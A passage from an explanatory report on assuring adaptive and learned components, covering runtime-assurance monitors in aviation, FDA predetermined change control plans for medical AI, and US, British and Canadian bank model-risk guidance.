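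- a switch, which passes on exactly one command at a time.

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit is called the predefined bounds, and runtime assurance has failed if the system crosses it. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches control to the recovery function. In the example above, the floor is the outer limit and the line 30 metres above it is the inner one. ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

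The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and D_R is the set in which a recovery function works, the system has coverage only in their overlap:

D = D_M ∩ D_R

If a monitor needs a terrain map and the recovery maneuver needs a minimum airspeed, they protect the aircraft only over mapped ground and above that speed. The operator may use runtime assurance only under those conditions.

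The 2021 edition is meant to let makers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But it also says designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function. The more often the function heads for the limit, the more often the monitor and fallback will fail to stop it. Suppose a controller heads for the limit once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail once in a million such emergencies. The aircraft then crosses the limit once in a billion flight hours, about the highest rate authorities allow for catastrophic failures. If a retrained controller heads for the limit every 10 hours, the aircraft crosses it every 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. A regulator who certifies only the limits therefore still needs to know, or to cap, how often the adaptive part heads for them.

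Compliance with F3269 is not itself an approval. ASTM expects the standard to help authorities accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods. When its committee wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

### NASA's adaptive controllers

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes a modified F-15 that NASA flew in 2006 with neural networks that learned in flight. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to its commands. Whenever the aircraft's response differed from the desired one by more than a set amount, the networks adjusted their weights until the error shrank, without needing a diagnosis of what had broken.

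The networks ran on a single experimental computer with no backup, so the team used the aircraft's flight-critical processors to limit the networks' commands. One safeguard, the "floating limiter", had fixed outer boundaries, and the experiment disengaged immediately if a command crossed them. Inside those boundaries, a narrower window moved with the command. Small commands could change at any rate within the window, and the window could move far enough to let the aircraft settle into a new balance after damage. A command that reached the window's edge could change only at a limited rate, and the experiment disengaged if the command stayed there. The limiter therefore allowed large, slow corrections but blocked sudden, extreme ones, such as a software fault might produce.

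The team simulated two kinds of damage. In the first, they locked the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick then produced only half the expected pitching force and also made the aircraft roll. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the networks' help. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that adaptation generally improved the pitch response but brought a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. In the second, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the angle of attack. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System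 (IFCS) Aircraft* (Bosworth) reports that adaptation improved the stability margin in that case.

NASA then tried simpler controllers on an F/A-18 in 2011. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues compared a non-adaptive controller with three adaptive ones, each with only two to four adaptive parameters. Pilots lined up a mark on their display with the wingtip of an aircraft ahead, held it there, and rated the handling.

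The results depended on the type of failure. In one test, the engineers made sideways stick movements also pitch the aircraft. When holding the mark, the three pilots rated the most complex adaptive controller as highly as the ordinary controller on an undamaged aircraft. In the other test, the left stabilator was frozen, and neither of the two pilots saw any improvement when lining up the mark. When holding it, one pilot rated every controller the same. The other preferred the simplest adaptive controller, but found that the next simplest made the aircraft more work to fly because one of its parameters kept changing. Over ten flights, NASA found several ways in which pilots and adaptive controllers could work against each other, and identified design fixes.

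These flights show that engineers can test a learning controller on a real aircraft inside enforced limits, and that adaptation can restore handling after some failures. They give much weaker support for leaving such a controller unverified in service, because there were few flights, the engineers chose the failures, and test pilots flew while a control room monitored them. NASA tried a different adaptive controller on the same F/A-18 and then included it in the baseline autopilot design for its Space Launch System rocket, according to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*. That controller adjusts a single overall gain, which is far easier to bound than a set of neural networks.

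### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the unverified component is the pilot. The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear.

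In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under 10 seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's page, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

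Auto GCAS applies the same check and the same manoeuvre whatever the cause of a dive, whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at the wrong thing. This is what we would expect from the Simplex argument. We can't tell from its record how it would perform with a controller that came near the limit every few minutes, because trained pilots very rarely need rescuing from the ground.

### Recent work on learned components

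Researchers are now applying the same pattern to more kinds of learned components. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. A filter built on these functions changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft in the safe set. This intervention is smoother than switching to a fallback, but it still requires a safe set.

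*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda published in October 2026, proposes a monitor that does not rely on a learned component's own confidence score. Formal verification would supply the monitor's structure, and tests of the finished system would set its thresholds. Every action would have to pass through a Simplex boundary before reaching the physical system.

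*GURU* moves further from the original setting, into engineering and operations work. Learned agents replace the complex controller, a rules engine replaces the decision logic, and the fallback is validated software such as a solver or a program that calculates orbits. This makes sense where such software exists, because it can supply an acceptable answer when the rules engine rejects the agent's, but many tasks have no validated program to fall back on.

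### The cost of needless switching

A monitor that trips early is safer only if its interventions are harmless and people leave it on. Pilots ignored earlier ground-warning systems or switched them off because those systems often warned too soon. An engineer on the Auto GCAS programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked its three main requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can also interrupt it or turn it off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch it off permanently after a single false pull-up.

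A 1995 study tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground and begin an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the earlier example, an aircraft sinking at 20 m/s covers 30 metres in that time. The monitor must trip at least 30 metres above the floor to be safe, and less than 60 metres above it to be tolerable.

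Uncertainty narrows that range. If the recovery might deliver only 8 m/s², the lower figure rises to 35 metres. If the altitude reading can also be wrong by 12.5 metres in either direction, the monitor has to trip at a reading of 47.5 metres, when the true height may be anywhere from 35 to 60 metres. With any larger error, no threshold can both ensure safety and prevent nuisance trips.

A mistaken intervention can also cause serious harm. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a false reading set off automatic commands from MCAS, although MCAS was not a runtime-assurance system. Any fallback that acts strongly carries the same danger, which is why ASTM requires checks on the data before they reach the monitor.

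### Assuring the monitor

Runtime assurance relies on verifying the monitor, the switch and the fallback rather than the complex controller. Under F3269, the designer assesses how severe a failure of the complex function would be and develops the protective components with corresponding rigor. For a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft, that normally means level A of DO-178C. The approach is worthwhile only if these components are much simpler than the complex function. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would do the job, since the extra parts add cost, testing and new ways to fail.

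The protective components must also keep running when the complex one fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system crash that also stops the decision logic or the simple controller. The original Simplex design doesn't protect against this. One remedy, described in *S3A* (2012), is to put the decision logic and the simple controller on a separate chip.

Some systems have no fallback simple enough to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. The fallback keeps proposing complete escape plans, and the monitor accepts a plan only after checking that it stays within limits and ends somewhere safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the system can still follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural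 networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevented collisions. Engineers do not have to verify the fallback, but the proof still relies on the checker and on its model of how the aircraft move.

### What a definable safe set requires

All of this presupposes a safe set that a monitor can enforce. For that, engineers need:

- a limit written in terms of specific quantities, so that any state is clearly inside or outside it;
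- a way to measure or calculate those quantities while the system runs, fast enough and with a known error;
- a model that bounds what can happen during the delay and the recovery, whatever the adaptive part does;
- a fallback that keeps the system inside the set from every state in it, without causing unacceptable harm of its own;
- a stated range of conditions in which all of this holds.

Auto GCAS meets these requirements for collisions with the ground, because height and speed are measurable and a pull-up is predictable. A cap on an insulin dose is also easy to state and check, though whether the dose is safe depends on the patient.

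NASA's F-15 team could not use a monitor to enforce its structural load limits in flight. The simulated failures put the control surfaces in unusual combinations that might have overstressed parts of the airframe. As a safety monitor, the team tried to run on board a model that predicted 45 loads across the aircraft, but it needed more memory than the flight processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model and its inputs would not have been accurate enough anyway. The team instead restricted the aircraft to manoeuvres with predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit, and watched the predictions from the control room.

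Good handling was even harder to turn into a limit. Schaefer and colleagues noted that fixed-wing aircraft had no accepted criterion for how much unwanted coupling between pitch and roll is too much. With the stabilator frozen, one F/A-18 pilot found the most complex adaptive controller predictable, while the other found the adaptive controllers' predictability poor. A monitor can cap the size and speed of a controller's commands, but it can't enforce good handling until someone defines it as a quantity the monitor can measure. The same difficulty arises when output filters on language models target harms such as misleading advice, which competent readers may judge differently.

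## How medical regulators approve a range of changes in advance

A runtime monitor is of little use with most diagnostic software, because nobody can tell at the time whether an answer is wrong. If a program misses a lung disease on a scan, the patient's doctors may not find out for months. Medical regulators therefore concentrate on examining software before it reaches patients. This slows makers who want to improve a model every few months, because each significant new version normally needs another submission.

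Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a maker can make changes that FDA has authorized in advance without a new FDA review of each one. The maker runs the agreed tests itself and releases the new version if it passes.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

FDA raised the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it a firm legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device law. FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, then replaced the final guidance in August 2025 with the version now in force. The 2025 version keeps the framework but cites a different legal source for its definition of AI, because the president had revoked the executive order cited in the 2024 text. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same three-part plan and limits on its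 use.

Health Canada and the UK medicines regulator joined FDA in publishing principles for such plans in 2023. The EU AI Act has a comparable exception for planned changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

Section 515C, titled *Predetermined change control plans for devices* in the U.S. Code, lets a maker change a device without a further submission if the change is consistent with an authorized plan. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker can't bring a weak device to market by promising that a later update will fix it.

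### What a plan contains

The plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. In the description, the manufacturer lists each intended change. The FDA recommends including a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from another manufacturer's scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of patients the device already serves.

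The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people who train the model.
- **Re-training:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift.
- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one.
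- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, how the labelling will change, and how the maker will monitor the device afterwards.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

If a version fails its performance tests, the maker must record the failure and hold the version back. But *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a regulatory specialist's comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that the maker may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, someone mislabelled a batch of test images, but repeated attempts make it more likely that a version will pass by luck. A version exactly at the limit of what is acceptable has a 5% chance of passing a typical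 test by luck, and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such tests on fresh data.

A manufacturer that wants to make an unlisted change, or that can't follow the protocol for a listed one, usually has to file a new submission. If it departs from the plan and releases the product anyway, the device is generally considered legally "adulterated and misbranded". Selling it across state lines is then illegal, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The manufacturer can leave a plan unused without penalty, but most changes to the plan itself need FDA's authorization.

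FDA reads these terms strictly. In one of its hypothetical examples, a maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol to determine the correct answers. The maker needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change.

A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. FDA generally expects the device to stay within its approved indications too (the conditions and patients for which doctors may use it), because the agency finds it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for others. In another FDA example, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary-care doctors. The plan lets the maker add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but the maker must go back to FDA before adding a thermographic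 camera or releasing a version for patients to use on their own.

### Automatic and local changes

The maker must state whether people will review each update or software will install it automatically. FDA treats automatic modification of a model as continuous learning and is willing to consider plans that include it. In the December 2024 text, FDA suggested that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency first, but it did not specify what boundaries would be enough.

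How well a boundary works depends on what the software may change. Suppose a hospital alarm sounds when a risk score passes a threshold, and the software may move that threshold between 0.60 and 0.70. The maker can test both ends before sale. Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, so on the same test cases, the results for any setting in between must fall between those two results. If the software may instead retrain a network with a million weights, the maker can't infer its behaviour from tests at the extremes, and a cap on each weight would reveal little about it. The maker would have to set the boundary on measured performance, and would need newly labelled cases for every update. Automatic updates are therefore easiest to justify when the software is allowed to change very little.

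Changes can also be global, where every device receives the same update, or local, where updates differ between devices, for instance to suit one hospital or one patient. FDA wants the maker to describe the conditions that call for local changes and to keep the labelling accurate for each site. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for particular hospitals and updates it only there. A local version may fit a hospital's patients better than a national one, but the maker will have fewer patients to test it on.

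### Changes to a component and its ordinary operation

A PCCP governs changes to a component, not how the component responds to each input. In the formula y = f(x; c(x, h)), a maker would use a PCCP to replace c with a new version, c′, or to retrain f. The maker does not need one for c to produce different settings for different patients, because FDA examined that behaviour when it authorized the device.

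In FDA's example of an ultrasound assistant, the software highlights possible abnormalities in the shoulder and automatically adjusts the scanner's settings during the scan. The plan covers retraining the model to detect abnormalities more accurately. The adjustments during each scan, like Control-IQ's dose adjustments, are part of the device's normal operation and don't depend on the plan.

The maker of an adaptive runtime component with fixed parameters may therefore never need a PCCP, however much the component's behaviour varies, but must support the whole range of that behaviour with evidence in the original submission. If the component learns in use, its maker can't avoid the rules on modifications by describing it as a fixed system with a memory, because FDA also counts changes that software makes to the model as modifications.

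### Testing a new version of a patient monitor

The FDA's fullest example is an intensive-care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it catches) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

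FDA left the numbers blank, but if the original catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 5 points, the maker must show that the new version catches more than 85%. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The maker must rule out a loss of 5 points or more, so a test too small to detect any difference doesn't count as a pass.

Say the new version catches 356 of 400 episodes, or 89%. Treating the original's 90% as exact, the maker calculates a one-sided 95% lower bound for the new version's sensitivity:

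0.89 − 1.645 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 400) ≈ 0.864

The bound of 86.4% is above 85%, so the version passes on sensitivity. If the maker had tested 100 episodes and the version had caught 89, the observed sensitivity would be the same, but the bound would be about 83.9% and the version would fail. Its true sensitivity might still be above 85%, but 100 episodes would be too few to establish that.

In practice, the 90% is also an estimate, and the design of the comparison matters as much as the number of episodes. The table shows the largest loss of sensitivity that remains plausible after each test, using the same 95% standard. The version passes if that loss is below 5 percentage points.

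| Comparison | 400 episodes | 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| New version against a fixed 90% | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Each version on its own set of episodes | 4.6 points | 8.1 points |
| Both versions on the same episodes | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |

The last row is a paired comparison and assumes that the two versions disagree on 5% of episodes. Out of 400 episodes, the original alone catches 12 and the new version alone catches 8. Running both versions on the same episodes removes much of the chance variation, because most episodes are easy for both or hard for both. This better design turns a failure on 100 episodes into a narrow pass. But that pass would depend on only five disagreements, so a careful maker would still collect more data.

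By the same arithmetic, local adaptation is hard to support. Suppose 50 hospitals use the monitor and each records 100 unstable episodes a year. A maker that wants 400 episodes for a global update can collect them across all the hospitals in about a month. If every hospital has its own version, each version would need four years. The maker could pool the results, but the average might hide a hospital whose version had got worse. Even with enough data from every hospital, if all 50 versions were exactly at the limit, two or three would probably pass by luck.

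### Fibresolve's second version

Makers rarely publish the tests they run under a PCCP. IMVARIA's Fibresolve is an exception. The program analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorized it and its PCCP in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version and includes authors from IMVARIA.

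The first version used only the scan. The second combines the first version with another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. If these data are missing, the program uses the first version alone. In the test, the program used the combination for 271 patients and the first version alone for 29. The plan covered adding this switch, and the program then chooses between the two for each patient without any filing.

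The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, which means the new version found 37 of the 83 patients instead of 34. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points, so the new version passed. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The new version also had to meet the original's absolute requirements of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%.

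This is good evidence that the second version is not much worse than the first, but only weak evidence that it is better. The extra data did not improve detection among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, where the program was weakest and both versions caught 11.8% of cases.

The margin was generous, since a fall of 10 points from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that the first version caught. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the plan's margin was based on the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version's performance. Oddly, a smaller original study would have justified an even larger loss, because its confidence interval would have been wider.

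The team also reused the patients on whom the first version had been successful. None of them had been in the training data, and using the same patients allowed a paired comparison. But the developers already knew how the first version had performed on this group, and if they keep testing new versions on it, they are increasingly likely to choose one that happens to suit those 300 people. The cases also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show whether either version has drifted since then. FDA asks makers how they will deal with both problems, but lets them decide the answers in each plan.

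### How many plans exist and what the public can see

Few makers use PCCPs. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts conflict with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found 22 radiology devices that FDA cleared with plans in 2025. Those two figures add up to 50, already more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Inconsistent FDA records may be part of the reason.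 For 9 of the 34 radiology devices in the preprint, the agency's public database did not match its summary of the device, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, supporting more equipment and optimizing the algorithm. There is no clear public evidence that FDA has authorized a plan that lets a device keep retraining itself in use. FDA had not authorized any continuously learning device by late 2024, and *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, still describes marketed devices as generally locked. FDA doesn't appear to have authorized any generative device by mid-2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. So far, makers seem to use PCCPs to release a series of fixed models more quickly.

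The public documents don't give enough detail to be sure. Eglovitch reports that in the sample Dabek and colleagues studied, 90% of plans had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The radiology preprint scored how fully FDA's public summaries described each plan, from 0 to 8. The average was 5, and some scored 0. The researchers found no predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining, and hardly any mention of continuous monitoring.

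FDA may have reviewed a full protocol and left the details out of the summary to protect trade secrets, so these scores don't show that the plans are weak. But a hospital can't check a plan without those details. Before installing an update to the patient monitor, for instance, it would want to know that the plan allowed a loss of up to 5 points of sensitivity, and how many episodes the maker had tested. Publishing these two numbers would hardly help a competitor copy the software. FDA already recommends that public summaries include testing methods and performance requirements. The preprint proposes making standardized reporting a condition of authorization, which would turn that recommendation into a requirement.

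### Small losses that add up

Small changes could add up to ruin a device if the maker compared each version only with the previous one. With a margin of 5 points, the monitor's sensitivity could fall from 90% to 40% over ten updates while passing every test. FDA prevents this by also requiring the maker to compare each version with the original, so sensitivity must stay above 85%.

The law has a similar safeguard for comparisons between products. In a 510(k) notification, a maker compares its device with an existing one, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code, only the version from before the plan's changes can serve as a predicate. Once FDA clears an updated version in a new submission, that version can become a predicate too. FDA doesn't intend to review the earlier changes again in that submission, but it wants to know how the device currently performs.

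Comparing a new version with the original detects only declines in what the plan measures. Suppose 10% of unstable episodes occur in patients with chronic lung disease, and the monitor's sensitivity for them falls from 90% to 80%. Overall sensitivity falls by one point, to 89%, and the version passes. A separate limit for these patients would be hard to enforce, because a test with 400 episodes would include only about 40 of theirs. Even if the new version caught 36 of the 40, matching the original 90%, the lower confidence bound would be about 82%, and the version would fail a test that required the bound to be within 5 points of the original rate. The maker would have to collect far more data from this group or accept a wider margin. FDA asks which high-risk subgroups the maker will evaluate, but does not set a minimum number of cases.

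The choice of measure can also hide a decline. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, objects that FDA's guidance doesn't specify how makers should quantify safety over time. In a simulated year of use, a model's ability to rank high-risk patients above low-risk ones stayed about the same, but the average gap between predicted and actual risk grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. This was a toy example of drift in a fixed model, so it isn't evidence that a PCCP has failed, but a maker that tested updates only on ranking could miss a similar decline. A ventilator program and a skin-lesion program can fail in different ways, so FDA should require measures in each plan that match how doctors use the output, rather than one measure for every device.

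### Changes that nobody listed

A maker has to write its plan before it knows what will go wrong or what it will discover. In FDA's patient-monitor example, one retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This would probably be the most valuable improvement, but the maker has to file a new submission to claim it because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Tandem's extension of Control-IQ to pregnant women would also have been hard to include in a plan, since it added a new group of patients.

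Makers can't easily solve this by listing every change they might want to make. Each change needs its own tests, and a long list gives FDA more to question. If the agency and the maker can't resolve a problem with the plan, FDA may authorize the device only after the maker withdraws the plan. A maker that expects one or two changes may find it simpler to file for each one separately, especially if the reviews take about ten weeks, as Tandem's did. This may partly explain why so few devices have plans, although Dabek and colleagues concluded that the barriers were still unidentified.

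The difficulty of listing changes in advance mostly limits a PCCP's usefulness rather than its safety, because an unexpected change goes to FDA, as it would have without a plan. The danger is greater when medical practice or the patients change quickly and the existing model gets worse. If the remedy is not on the list, or the plan requires labelled data that nobody has yet, the maker must choose between leaving the old model in use and withdrawing it while preparing a submission.

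Somebody also has to notice the decline. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation isn't a reportable event. If the patient monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 84% over two years, each missed episode may look like an isolated error. The maker will see the pattern only if it keeps comparing the alarms with what happened to the patients.

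## How bank supervisors rely on monitoring models in use

Banks learn which borrowers repaid and routinely compare those results with their models' predictions. The same kind of comparison would expose a failing patient monitor. Because banks can make this comparison, supervisors let them introduce, recalibrate and replace most models without prior approval, and expect them to validate and monitor those models.

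The main argument for this freedom is that a frozen credit model can quickly become inaccurate. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans of $10,000 each and loses half the money on every default. If 4% of borrowers default in a year, it loses $2 million. If a recession raises the rate to 6%, it loses $3 million, and a frozen model keeps pricing new loans for a 4% default rate. Fraud models can become outdated even faster, because fraudsters look for whatever the current model misses. A bank that had to wait ten weeks for permission to update its model, about as long as Tandem waited for each change to its label, would keep losing money during the wait.

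A large bank may run hundreds of models, and its staff know its customers better than an agency could. The bank loses money when a model is too lenient. It has less reason to notice when a model is too strict, because wrongly refusing an applicant costs it only the profit on one loan, and it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Supervisors therefore examine how the bank checks its models instead of relying on its self-interest alone.

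### What SR 11-7 asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out those checks in guidance issued in April 2011. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017. The guidance had four main elements. They apply to the credit model from the first section, which re-estimates default probabilities every month.

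The first element was conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design and assumptions suit the model's purpose. If the bank has 1,000 loans and 4% default in a year, about three default in a typical month. An estimate based on a single month would double if six loans defaulted that month, so a reviewer should object to the design before looking at any results.

Ongoing monitoring meant checking that the software ran as intended, that the model still suited current customers and markets, and that its outputs were reasonable compared with those of alternative models. Outcomes analysis meant comparing predictions with what happened. If the model predicts 40 defaults among 1,000 borrowers and 60 occur, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, which would normally change the number by only about six either way. But the bank needs a year of repayments to make that comparison.

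The guidance called the last element "effective challenge", meaning that people who did not build the model should criticize it. They need the expertise to find its faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

SR 11-7 also expected banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. A model that recalibrates monthly goes through twelve versions between annual reviews. Reviewers can't study every version in depth, so they have to validate the update rule, for example by running it on data from the 2008 recession to check whether the model's estimates would have adjusted quickly enough.

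### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the four elements but puts more weight on materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, measured for instance by portfolio size. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.

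If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A recalibrating model that prices 1% of a bank's loans might count as immaterial. If the bank extended it to every loan, the model would warrant much closer oversight, even though nobody had changed its code.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models. They also weakened the guidance, so that it sets no enforceable standards and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, they may still act on legal violations or "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

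The most useful provision for models that recalibrate is that validation can be timed according to how often and how much a model changes. But the agencies mainly treat recalibration as something a bank considers after monitoring reveals a problem. When software recalibrates a model automatically, the bank has to monitor the recalibration as well.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, because the agencies consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic systems take actions, such as making payments, as well as producing answers.) The agencies leave each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls these systems need. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a bank steered a language model with a simple rule-based gate, the guidance would therefore not cover the model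 or, taken alone, the gate.

### The request for information and OCC's framework

The agencies planned to follow up on that exclusion. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied SR 26-2, announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI.

The agencies don't appear to have issued the request, so we know its subject but not its questions. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned, and said it would gather input without imposing rules. The list in OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, does not include it.

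The OCC has given its examiners a framework for AI systems, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. According to the framework itself (OCC, 2026), it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the others.

Under the framework, a bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, its authority to act and the level of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. The same approach makes sense for adaptive runtime components, because even a crude gate can do a lot of damage if its output goes straight to a payment system.

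Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists reversibility among the factors for classifying a use. Banks may adapt their checks to how fast a system changes and to whether it relies on a model that a supplier continuously updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Most of these points describe what a bank "may" do, and the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

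Examiners can still ask banks difficult questions without a rule. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argued that banks must confront the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. Both are probably right that banks are under pressure, but a bank preparing for an examination still has no agreed test to meet.

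### The British and Canadian versions

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. The statement applies to banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

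The British definition of a model is broader than the American one. SR 26-2 covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", while SS1/23 also covers methods with qualitative outputs, which can include text from a language model. The British regulator also asks firms to consider applying relevant parts of its principles to important rule-based methods that fall outside the definition.

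SS1/23 does not prohibit models that recalibrate dynamically, but they remain subject to validation and monitoring. The bank therefore has to decide when a series of automatic adjustments amounts to a change that needs a new validation. Small adjustments can accumulate, as they can under FDA's change plans, so the bank needs to compare each version with the last one that independent reviewers approved.

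Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude generative AI. Once it takes effect, a steered language model could therefore fall under the model risk guideline at a Canadian bank but not under the equivalent guidance at an American one.

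### What a stability index can detect

All these regimes rely on a bank noticing when a model has stopped working. Because defaults take months to appear, banks also watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the mix of applicants. A common measure is the population stability index:

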